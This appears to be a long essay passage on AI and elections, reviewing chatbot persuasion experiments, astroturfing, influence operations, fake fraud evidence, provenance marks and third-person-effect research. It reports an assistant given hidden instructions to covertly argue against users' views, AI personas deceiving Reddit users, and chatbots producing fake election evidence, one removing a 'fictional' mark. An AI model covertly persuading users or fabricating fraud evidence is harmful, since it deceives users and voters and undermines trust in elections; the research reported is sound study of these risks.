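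The paid invitation is limited more by how few votes it could win than by its price. The researchers estimate that if it reached 130 million Americans, it would win about 57,000 votes, less than 0.04% of those cast in the 2024 presidential election.

Campaigns that use AI to contact voters could also lose goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described various kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people found contact through an AI less acceptable than contact with a human campaigner, and it lowered their opinion of the organisation behind it. Participants judged only descriptions, though, and some might feel differently after a polite and well-informed chat with an AI.

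### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that runs a popular assistant can try to persuade its users without recruiting anyone. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly, but they might miss a subtler attempt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

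The researchers built an assistant with web search and voice features, using DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups in August 2026. The control group kept the ordinary assistant. In the stealth group, hidden instructions told the assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income in the final survey.

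The study's design gave stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about basic income, and the topic fits easily into conversations about jobs or money. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well) in brackets. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average.

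| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month, in points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| People compared | 2,566 | 1,406 |

The stealth effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect on the hypothetical vote is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. But even if two-thirds of that effect wore off within a month, as in the US candidate study, about 0.12 would remain, more than three times the stealth effect.

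Chances to bring up basic income were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and the passages that named it had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

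The rarity of persuasive arguments only partly explains the small effect. Among people who received an argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136). People whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people only weakly, however often an assistant repeats it.

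People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. However, they trusted it as much as the control group did and used it about as often during the experiment.

A determined company could go further by training the model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, or by raising politics more often, although users would then be more likely to notice. But Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on divisive issues or in a prominent election. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could regularly ask it the same questions and watch for a political turn. These audits would act on the company responsible rather than on voters, so anyone who proposes restricting voters would have to explain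 why audits are not enough.

### From opinions to actions

Elections also depend on who turns out, and a chatbot may be better at getting people to act than at changing their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI that either tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or discussed something neutral. Signing meant leaving the survey and entering a real name and email address. The persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

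Conversations full of facts were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its own side than by using it to change opinions, and experiments that measure only opinions would miss that gain. But signing a petition takes a minute and voting can take an hour, so the effect on turnout is probably smaller than the effect on signing. The researchers also paid these participants, so a campaign would have the same difficulty getting people to chat.

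### The arithmetic of an election

A rough formula combines these findings:

change in vote share = effect on each person × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts until the vote

If the technique reaches 5% of voters and a third of the 3.9-point US effect lasts, the result is 3.9 × 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.07 points. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. It treats a point on the 100-point candidate scale as a point of vote share, which roughly matches the one American in 25 who switched their stated vote. It also assumes that everyone reached starts on the other side and that only one campaign uses the technique. If both sides use it, much of the effect cancels out.

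| Scenario | Effect (points) | Voters reached | Share that lasts | Change in vote share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic illustration | 3.9 | 5% | one third | 0.07 |
| Response rate from Meta's advertisements | 3.9 | 0.9% | one third | 0.01 |
| Chats on the eve of the vote | 3.9 | 5% | all | 0.20 |
| Effect found in Canada and Poland | 10 | 5% | one third | 0.17 |
| Most persuasive model, on people who disagree | 26.1 | 5% | one third | 0.44 |
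| Half of all voters reached | 3.9 | 50% | one third | 0.65 |
| Canadian and Polish effect, half of all voters reached | 10 | 50% | one third | 1.67 |
| Stealth persuasion by an assistant that half of voters use | 1 | 50% | all | 0.50 |

The last row uses the change in the hypothetical vote on basic income, an average that already includes users who never saw an argument. Given its confidence interval, the true figure could be from −0.8 to about 1.9 points.

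Whether these changes affect who wins depends on how close the election is. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points, so a shift of 0.12 points from him to Trump would have reversed the result. Even the basic illustration produces about half that shift. Elections that close are uncommon, though, and other small influences, such as the weather, can also decide them.

The Polish presidential election of 2025 is a more useful test, because it was close but not exceptionally so, and the chatbots had large effects there. Karol Nawrocki beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 50.9% to 49.1%, so a shift of 0.9 points would have reversed the result. If a third of a 10-point effect lasted, Trzaskowski's campaign would have needed persuasive conversations with about 27% of voters, which is more than half of Nawrocki's supporters. If all the conversations had taken place on the last day and none of the effect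 had faded, it would have needed about 9% of voters, or roughly one in six of Nawrocki's supporters. Chen and colleagues got fewer than one in a hundred people to chat, even when they offered money.

An advocate of restriction who cites the 10-point result alone has therefore shown only one of the three factors. The harm may still be real, but present evidence suggests that the chatbots reach too few voters to cause it.

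### The 2024 forecasts and the 2026 midterms

The best-known sceptics are Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study how people use news and misinformation. In 2023, with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, they argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that there was already far more false content than people wanted to read, so adding more would change little. They also argued that people who want to believe false stories do not need them to be better produced, and that personalised messages have less effect than people suppose. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay applied this reasoning to elections, including those of 2024, and concluded that the evidence did not justify the alarm. Campaigns of every kind struggle to change votes, and voters mostly rely on loyalties and experience formed long before.

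The experiments support them on personalisation and on the difficulty of winning people's attention. But the experiments also show that a conversation with a chatbot can be far more persuasive than an advertisement, so the "yet" in the title matters. In September 2026 Simon published an article in the newsletter *Transformer* that called AI "a worryingly-good persuader" but advised readers not to panic.

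The 2026 US midterm elections were a new test of the warnings, which returned before the vote, for example in The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Campaigns used AI on a much larger scale than in 2024. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts this spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and reports that Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads. The 2024 figure would then be about $62,000 at most, which is so low that the count probably missed some ads. The 2026 total was still small next to the roughly $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the cycle.

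Such totals leave out much AI-made material. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on the websites, posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. AI content rose significantly, and campaigns often did not disclose it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents, as one would expect of a tool that makes campaigning cheaper. Candidates in states with laws on deceptive AI content in elections did not use measurably less, although those laws cover only deceptive material.

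Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, defeating the party behind most of the AI ads, and that public anger about AI data centres helped them in important races. AI may have moved more votes as an issue than as a campaign tool. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas.

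Simon and Altay would have predicted this outcome, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. Nobody showed the ads to a random half of the electorate, and no election result can reveal an effect of a fraction of a point. More importantly, AI makes ads cheaper to produce, but a campaign has to pay as much as before to put them in front of voters. Because the campaigns used AI to make ads, the midterms provide little evidence about persuasive conversations, the one technique that worked so well in experiments.

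*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions to chatbots were factual, such as the date of the vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with its assistant Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

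For these users, a chatbot's factual mistakes may be a greater risk than persuasion. In a test that Bode and Groome describe, chatbots answered questions about where, when and how to vote accurately about 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. If everyone in Pew's 8% had asked one such question, about one adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer.

### Stronger models and daily use

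Most of the experiments used older models. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that chatbots only matched human campaigners on video. By June 2026 AI was beating expert human persuaders in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Velez and colleagues also tested their two models in separate one-off chats about basic income, where Claude Sonnet 5 moved people by 0.815 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.560. The 2024 and 2025 figures are therefore probably too low for a single conversation with the best current model.

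But a more persuasive model changes only one factor in the formula. Doubling the persuasive effect in the basic illustration raises the result from 0.07 to 0.13 points. Reach could grow far more, because campaigns now reach a tiny share of voters this way and a widely used assistant could reach most of them.

Daily use of AI assistants could increase their reach without any campaign paying for it. If a fifth of voters regularly asked an assistant whom to vote for, the opportunities for political conversation that were rare in the stealth experiment would become common, because voters would start the conversations themselves. The company that trained the assistant would then have more influence than any advertiser. Rival companies might balance one another, as newspapers with different owners sometimes do, but only if voters used different products.

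The stealth experiment gives some reason to doubt that familiarity alone would make people easier to persuade. Participants who trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But three months is short compared with years of relying on an assistant for work, health and money.

Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that the data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences. In the British experiments, no method of tailoring added more than one point, which suggests that narrower targeting will add less than the companies hope.

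### Whether training people helps

A short lesson about AI would be a milder remedy than any limit on democratic participation, if it made people harder to mislead. Early results are encouraging. Reed Orchinik and David Rand reported in September 2026 that a brief lesson in AI literacy, covering how AI works and where it goes wrong, helps protect people against AI political persuasion. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the researcher Jillian Fisher describes work suggesting that people who know more about AI are less easily swayed by it. Those people may differ in other ways, so a trial that assigns the lesson at random is better evidence.

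Telling people that they are talking to a machine does not seem to make it less persuasive. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and the two versions were equally persuasive. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that an AI was about to try to change their minds, and it often did. An "AI-generated" label may be useful for other reasons, but voters probably need to know something more specific, such as that a chatbot offering many facts tends to get more of them wrong. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found in 2026 that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

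Lessons should also be judged by whether they make people more sceptical of false claims while leaving them open to true ones, rather than by how much they reduce persuasion overall. About four-fifths of the claims in the British experiments were accurate, and a voter who changes her mind because of an accurate claim is responding as a democratic citizen should. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. People who learned to distrust every chatbot would lose that benefit too.

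## Fake citizens, fake evidence and automated petitions

Between elections, governments learn what citizens want from public consultations, letters, petitions and the press. Forgers can damage these channels without changing anyone's mind. If most of the comments a regulator receives come from people who do not exist, the real commenters still hold their opinions, but nobody can tell which comments are theirs. A fake video does similar harm to voters if it convinces half the country that officials rigged an honest count.

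A state has a better case for acting against forgery than against persuasion, because someone who sends a thousand letters under false names reduces the influence of everyone who sent one. But checks meant to stop forgers can also keep citizens from participating.

### Invented people

Astroturfing means disguising an organised campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. An organiser can fake a response to a public consultation by collecting real or invented names, attaching a message to each, submitting them all by computer and citing the total as evidence of public opinion.

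In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million comments supporting the rules, using software that made up names. The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that sent more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Its marketing firms were supposed to recruit real people with gift cards and prize draws, but mostly used people's names without their consent. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew.

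The fake comments probably did not change the outcome. US agencies must consider the arguments in comments but need not count them, and the commission's chairman had announced his plan before most of the comments arrived. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, was also able to separate out the real comments. He isolated about 800,000 that were not copies of a standard text and found that 99.7% opposed the repeal.

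Singel could do this because the fakes reused the same wording, but generative AI can word every message differently. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants, around the 2024 elections there. Interviewees reported fewer deceptive deepfakes than people had expected. In Taiwan the bigger concern was campaigns that made an opinion look more common than it was, partly by having AI reword one message many times. Saloni Dash and colleagues tested this technique on 1,200 Americans. Reworded messages made participants think more of the public believed a false claim, while identical copies did not.

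Legislators cannot easily spot AI-written messages either. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *How AI Threatens Democracy*, describe sending about 35,000 emails to 7,200 US state legislators in 2020, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early language model that wrote far worse than today's models. On three of the six issues, legislators answered both kinds equally often. On the other three, they answered the AI's emails about two percentage points less often.

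Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas, each with a stable identity and a memory of past conversations. They could join real communities, adjust their messages to people's reactions and create a false impression of consensus. Researchers at the University of Zurich had already tried part of this by running AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for four months without telling its members. The accounts posted almost 1,800 comments under identities that included a rape victim and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. According to the researchers' draft paper, no member said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

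### The Iranian journalists

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not solve such operations' main problem, which was getting content in front of people in a credible way. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got around this problem. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles for small media outlets. They published almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran.

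The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the authors. Other articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can post without editorial review. OpenAI judged that placing stories in established outlets reached more people than using fake social media accounts. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Darren Linvill as saying the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

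Russian operators caught at the same time claimed a bigger success, though they had used AI mainly to write reports to their bosses. They said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles in the Second World War. A Polish outlet covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their accounts are poor evidence of their influence. But OpenAI confirmed this chain of events, and the deception needed very little AI.

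### Proving that someone is real

The easiest way to protect a public consultation from fake comments is to ignore how many comments it receives. A million copies of an argument then count no more than one, and nobody has to prove who they are. But this does not help a legislator who uses letters to judge how strongly people feel.

For that purpose, someone has to check that the writers exist. A two-minute check would take someone with a million invented citizens about 33,000 hours to complete for all of them. AI agents can now do much of this work, so the check has to require something software can't easily obtain, such as a code posted to a home address. People without a fixed address would then need another way to take part.

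Requiring real names is a stronger measure with much greater risks. From 2007 South Korea made users of large websites verify their identity before commenting. According to government figures, the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of one company's sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down the law. The law targeted abuse rather than invented people, so its failure does not prove that identity checks cannot stop astroturfing, but it does show that collecting everyone's identity can put their personal data at risk.

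In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials as a way to avoid most of this problem. A government or other trusted body checks once that someone is a real person and puts a cryptographic credential on their phone. When the person comments on a website, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website also gets a code that stays the same each time the person returns, so one person cannot pose as a hundred. Each website gets a different code, so websites cannot use the codes to combine their records.

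The design protects anonymity only if the issuer cannot trace how people use their credentials. People can also sell or lend them, and a hostile government could refuse to issue them to its opponents. Several competing issuers would reduce that danger, but would let each person hold several credentials.

Editors can already check unknown writers by asking for references and a phone call, and the Iranian operation is a reason to do so. They can keep a writer's real name private. A rule requiring them to publish it would hurt Iranian dissidents who write under pseudonyms for their safety.

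### Invented evidence of fraud

Fake evidence of election fraud usually supports a story people already know, such as a stranger stuffing ballots into a drop box. A forger makes an image or document that fits the story and posts it around the time of the vote. Politicians can then cite it to reject the result or to demand limits on postal voting, which can lead to restrictions on real voters.

Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, posed as believers in election conspiracies and put false claims to six chatbots. Every chatbot rejected every claim, even under pressure. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) similarly reports that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time. In the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden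 of the Brennan Center said the results had surprised him, though half of the answers contained an error or a bad citation.

The tests on making fakes went much worse. The researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for producing fake evidence. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. Every AI tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes from these prompts. Ahmed describes an invented raid on people registering voters and a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only if it was marked as fictional, but a faster version removed the mark. Runway, a video and image tool, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary post, but Google's Gemini put the ballots back.

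The researchers repeated the tests that October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of six companies had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered the fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. OpenAI's improvement may be narrow, since NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the company's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates in 80% of tests.

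### Los Angeles, June 2026

These tests measured what the tools can make, but fraud stories do not depend on the tools. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, PolitiFact (2026) examined a fake picture of a California voter stuffing ballots into a box. It was easy to expose because it carried the Gemini logo, the lettering on the box was warped, and Google's software found its invisible watermark.

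A bigger rumour that month involved no AI. Prominent conservatives said that one update to the count had added 24,000 ballots, none of them for the candidate Spencer Pratt. PolitiFact explains that news websites had briefly shown muddled totals because their automated data lagged. The federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, whose office Trump said was investigating fraud, checked the county's records and called the claim false. Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026) describes how the rumour still spread to people close to the president.

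Genuine footage can serve the same purpose. In January 2025 a radio host posted a clip of an election worker in neighbouring Orange County scanning the same batch of ballots three times. The Los Angeles Times' *O.C. Registrar of Voters debunks viral election fraud claim* (2025) reports that the clip spread widely, soon after a grand jury found no evidence of fraud there. Better fakes will matter most when people want evidence for a specific accusation and have no mix-up or odd clip to use.

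The best protection against all three is a count that people can check. Norden said that almost every state except Louisiana now keeps a paper record of every vote, which officials can recount if someone claims the machines were rigged. California's attorney general told LAist that Los Angeles County also livestreams its count and lets people visit. Neither measure reduces voters' anonymity. The burden falls on election workers, about 30% of whom say they have faced threats, abuse or harassment. More video also gives people more clips to misread.

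### Marks on images and the liar's dividend

A provenance mark records where an image came from. It can be a visible label, data attached to the file, or a pattern in the pixels that only software can read. Since August 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required large AI companies to mark the images their tools make and to offer free detection tools. But companies can use marks that other companies' tools cannot read. In the Brennan Center's tests after the law took effect, only Gemini looked for the attached data. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots do not look for any marks.

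Marking AI images cannot help with fakes made on open models by users who switch the marking off. If people come to assume that unmarked images are genuine, those fakes could even become more credible.

The reverse problem is the liar's dividend, the benefit a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In August 2024 Trump said Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at a rally near Detroit, though thousands of people had attended and many had filmed it.

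Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal and then read a fictional response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked on members of both parties when they read about the scandal, but largely failed when they saw it on video. The researchers found no fall in general trust in the media.

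The result on video is reassuring but dated, because the experiments took place before convincing AI video was common. The dividend depends on doubt, and an earlier experiment shows how a fake can create it. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Trump. About 36% of those who saw a deceptive cut were unsure whether it was real, compared with about 28% of those who saw the full video, which revealed the trick. Only around 16% were fooled, but the uncertainty lowered people's trust in news on social media.

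To counter the dividend, people need a way to prove that a recording is real. Some cameras can now attach a signed record of when and how they took a picture. An election office could sign its counting footage with almost no burden on anyone. But if courts or news outlets demanded signatures from everybody, a genuine clip from a cheap old phone would look suspect, and a worker who filmed a real fraud might reveal which device she used. A signature should therefore count in a recording's favour without making unsigned recordings suspect.

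### Cheap initiatives

A citizens' initiative lets people put a proposed law to a public vote if enough of them sign a petition. The political scientist David Altman has argued that such votes give discontent a lawful outlet. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he now warns that AI could make them a cause of instability.

His argument starts from the resources an initiative requires. Organisers have to draft a law, collect signatures and run a campaign, which has usually taken money, volunteers and years of work. AI can draft the text, identify likely supporters and write to each of them, so more initiatives reach the ballot, and faster, before citizens have had time to discuss them. Meanwhile, AI personas drown out the civic groups that would normally organise the debate.

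Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts an initiative for mass deportations, organises the signatures in days and fills online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and riots and a constitutional crisis follow.

The scenario is fiction, and some of Altman's real examples are weak. He sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit referendum, which took place before today's generative AI existed. He also cites the fake recording of a liberal politician that circulated before Slovakia's 2023 election. He calls that election razor-thin, but the winning party finished about five points ahead.

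Better evidence comes from British experiments in which a chatbot got more people to sign real petitions, though those petitions were online. California requires 546,651 valid signatures to put a new law on the 2026 ballot, and voters must sign on paper, so someone still has to collect the signatures in person. Online systems don't have this obstacle. For example, the European Citizens' Initiative collects a million signatures online, but it can only ask the European Commission to propose a law.

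Cheaper drafting also lets a tenants' group that could never afford a lawyer write a competent proposal, a democratic benefit that Altman's scenario leaves out. A ban on AI drafting would take this ability away from the tenants, while wealthy groups could still pay lawyers.

Altman wants to keep initiatives and proposes watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of the algorithms that spread campaign messages. None of these limits the right to start an initiative or vote on one. Watermarks are the weakest of the three here, because a campaign can remove them from text by rewriting it. Public-interest platforms could help voters understand a measure, as long as the government of the day does not control the answers.

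His preferred future, which he calls augmented deliberation, also has to overcome a problem that Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes. Citizens' panels discuss a question in depth but involve few people, while referendums involve many people with little discussion. Oregon has combined the two since 2010 without AI. A panel of about 20 randomly chosen voters studies a measure for several days, and the state prints its findings in the pamphlet that goes to every voter.

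### Signature audits and higher thresholds

Forged signatures are a separate danger, and states already know how to find them. In California, each county first checks a random sample of 500 signatures or 3%, whichever is larger. The state then estimates the total number of valid signatures. The petition qualifies if the estimate is above 110% of the requirement and fails if it is below 95%. Anything in between requires a full check.

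Suppose organisers submit 700,000 signatures, and 80% of a sample of 21,000 are valid. The estimated number of valid signatures is 560,000, only 102% of the requirement, so the counties check every signature. The margin of error on the 80% is about half a percentage point. The audit puts little burden on honest organisers, and it works equally well whether a person or a machine forged the names.

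Governments can also raise the number of signatures or the share of votes that an initiative needs. This would reduce the number of initiatives, but it would not distinguish forged support from real support. Suppose an initiative needs 500,000 signatures, and AI cuts the cost of each from $8 to $6. To bring the total cost back to $4 million, the state would have to require about 667,000. A volunteer group without AI that gathers ten signatures an hour would then need 66,700 hours instead of 50,000, while a wealthy campaign using AI would still pay $4 million.

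Ohio shows how easily a higher threshold can serve the people who propose it. In August 2023, its Republican legislators asked voters to raise the majority needed for constitutional amendments from 50% to 60%. They said this would protect the constitution from outside interests, but the secretary of state, Frank LaRose, told supporters it was "100% about" stopping an abortion-rights amendment due that November. Voters rejected the change by 57% to 43%, and the abortion amendment then passed with about 57%. A 60% rule would have blocked that amendment as well as Altman's hypothetical deportation law.

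### When a safeguard becomes a barrier

The table compares the remedies by what they cost the people they are supposed to protect.

| Remedy | Works best against | Cost to anonymity | Cost to poorer citizens and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on AI images | Fakes from mainstream tools | Low, if the mark identifies the tool and not the user | Low |
| Signed camera recordings | False claims that real footage is fake | High for whistleblowers if the record identifies a device | High if people distrust unsigned clips from old phones |
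| Disclosure of funders | Paid campaigns posing as popular movements | High for supporters of unpopular causes | Paperwork, unless small donors are exempt |
| Real-name identity check | Mass fake comments | High | High for people without documents |
| Personhood credential | Mass fake comments and personas | Low, if the issuer cannot trace its use | Moderate, since it needs a phone and a first identity check |
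| Signature audit | Forged petitions | Low, since signers already give their names | Low, if people can correct mistakes |
| Higher threshold | The number of initiatives, forged or real | None | High, especially for volunteers |

Disclosure rules might have exposed the broadband industry's role in 2017, but governments can also use them against a group's members. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, whose members risked their jobs and safety if their names came out. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the group could keep the list private. A rule that covers large payments to campaign firms, but not ordinary members, would apply to the broadband campaign without endangering people like the NAACP's members.

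A safeguard serves participation when it makes forgery much harder and honest participation only slightly harder. It becomes a barrier when it penalizes citizens for someone else's forgery and gives them no chance to correct the problem. In 2022 Michigan's elections bureau found that 36 paid collectors had submitted at least 68,000 invalid signatures on candidates' petitions. Five of the ten Republicans running for governor lost their places on the ballot, although the bureau had no evidence that they knew about the forgery. They could not collect new signatures because the deadline had passed. The bureau could hardly have accepted forged names, but an earlier deadline for checking signatures, with time to replace invalid ones, would have protected the petition process without reducing voters' choice.

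Los Angeles County gave its voters that second chance in June 2026. Townhall (2026) reproduces the county's reply to a rumour that it had thrown out 18,000 votes for Pratt. The county said it had challenged 9,713 postal ballots across all contests because the signatures did not match its records, and another 2,991 because they were unsigned. It said it had contacted all 12,704 voters to explain how they could still have their ballots counted.

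## How warnings about disinformation raise support for restriction

AI's measured effects on voters are small so far, but public support for controlling a medium depends on how dangerous people believe it is. If that belief can grow when the threat does not, a government can win support for controls without showing that the threat is large.

### Other people's gullibility

Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, proposed that people expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves, and that this expectation can lead them to act. Monck (2007), in *The Third Person Effect*, quotes one of his examples, two 1945 surveys in which nearly four out of five Americans said the Nazis' mass killing of Jews had not changed their own attitude to Jews in the United States. In one of the surveys, more than half expected it to change other people's attitudes.

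Davison thought people's tendency to believe that the media influence others more than themselves might help explain censorship. In his account, the censor never admits to being influenced and worries about others with "impressionable minds". Roger L'Estrange printed his 1663 complaint about newspapers in a newspaper he edited.

Richard Perloff counted 14 studies of the third-person effect between 1983 and 1992, and 13 of them found it. *The third-person effect and attitudes toward freedom of expression*, a thesis from the University of Tennessee, found that people supported restrictions more strongly the more they thought media messages affected others and the less they thought the messages affected them. In *Behind the third-person effect* (2001), a paternalistic attitude was the best predictor of support for censorship.

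Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, applied the idea to misinformation. They asked about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States how dangerous misinformation was, and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. They also tested other possible reasons for worry, such as dislike of new technology. The strongest predictor of worry was the gap between how well people thought they could spot misinformation and how well they thought others could, especially when the others were strangers. In a second pair of surveys, people who worried more were also more willing to like and share alarmist headlines about misinformation.

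The amount of misinformation around people seems to have little effect on how much they fear it. Altay and Acerbi cite a cross-country comparison that found no relation between fear of misinformation and either how common it was or how free the press was.

These correlational surveys cannot show whether people misjudge others or themselves. People who think they are harder to fool than strangers may overestimate strangers' gullibility or underestimate their own. Davison raised the second possibility in 1983, and the chatbot experiments give it some support, because participants who knew that an AI would try to persuade them often changed their minds. If people do underestimate their own gullibility, the fear of disinformation is partly justified, but officials and judges may be just as overconfident.

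### What one alarming article did

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested whether warnings about disinformation change people's support for restrictions. They preregistered their hypotheses and, on 9 May 2022, recruited 1,800 Americans online, of whom 1,790 passed an attention check. Before answering the questions, 596 people read an alarmist article about disinformation and 590 read a balanced one. A control group of 604 read no article.

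Both articles looked like ordinary journalism and contained nothing false. The alarmist article presented three academic studies that people often cite as evidence of the danger, and described how governments had reacted. The balanced article described the same three studies in almost the same words, then added three others that found online disinformation had limited reach and effects.

The table shows how far each article moved people from the control group on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

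| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| How big a problem disinformation is | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Support for restrictive rules on online speech | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
| Satisfaction with how US democracy works | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.09) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
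| Accepting election results even if the winners used false claims | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |
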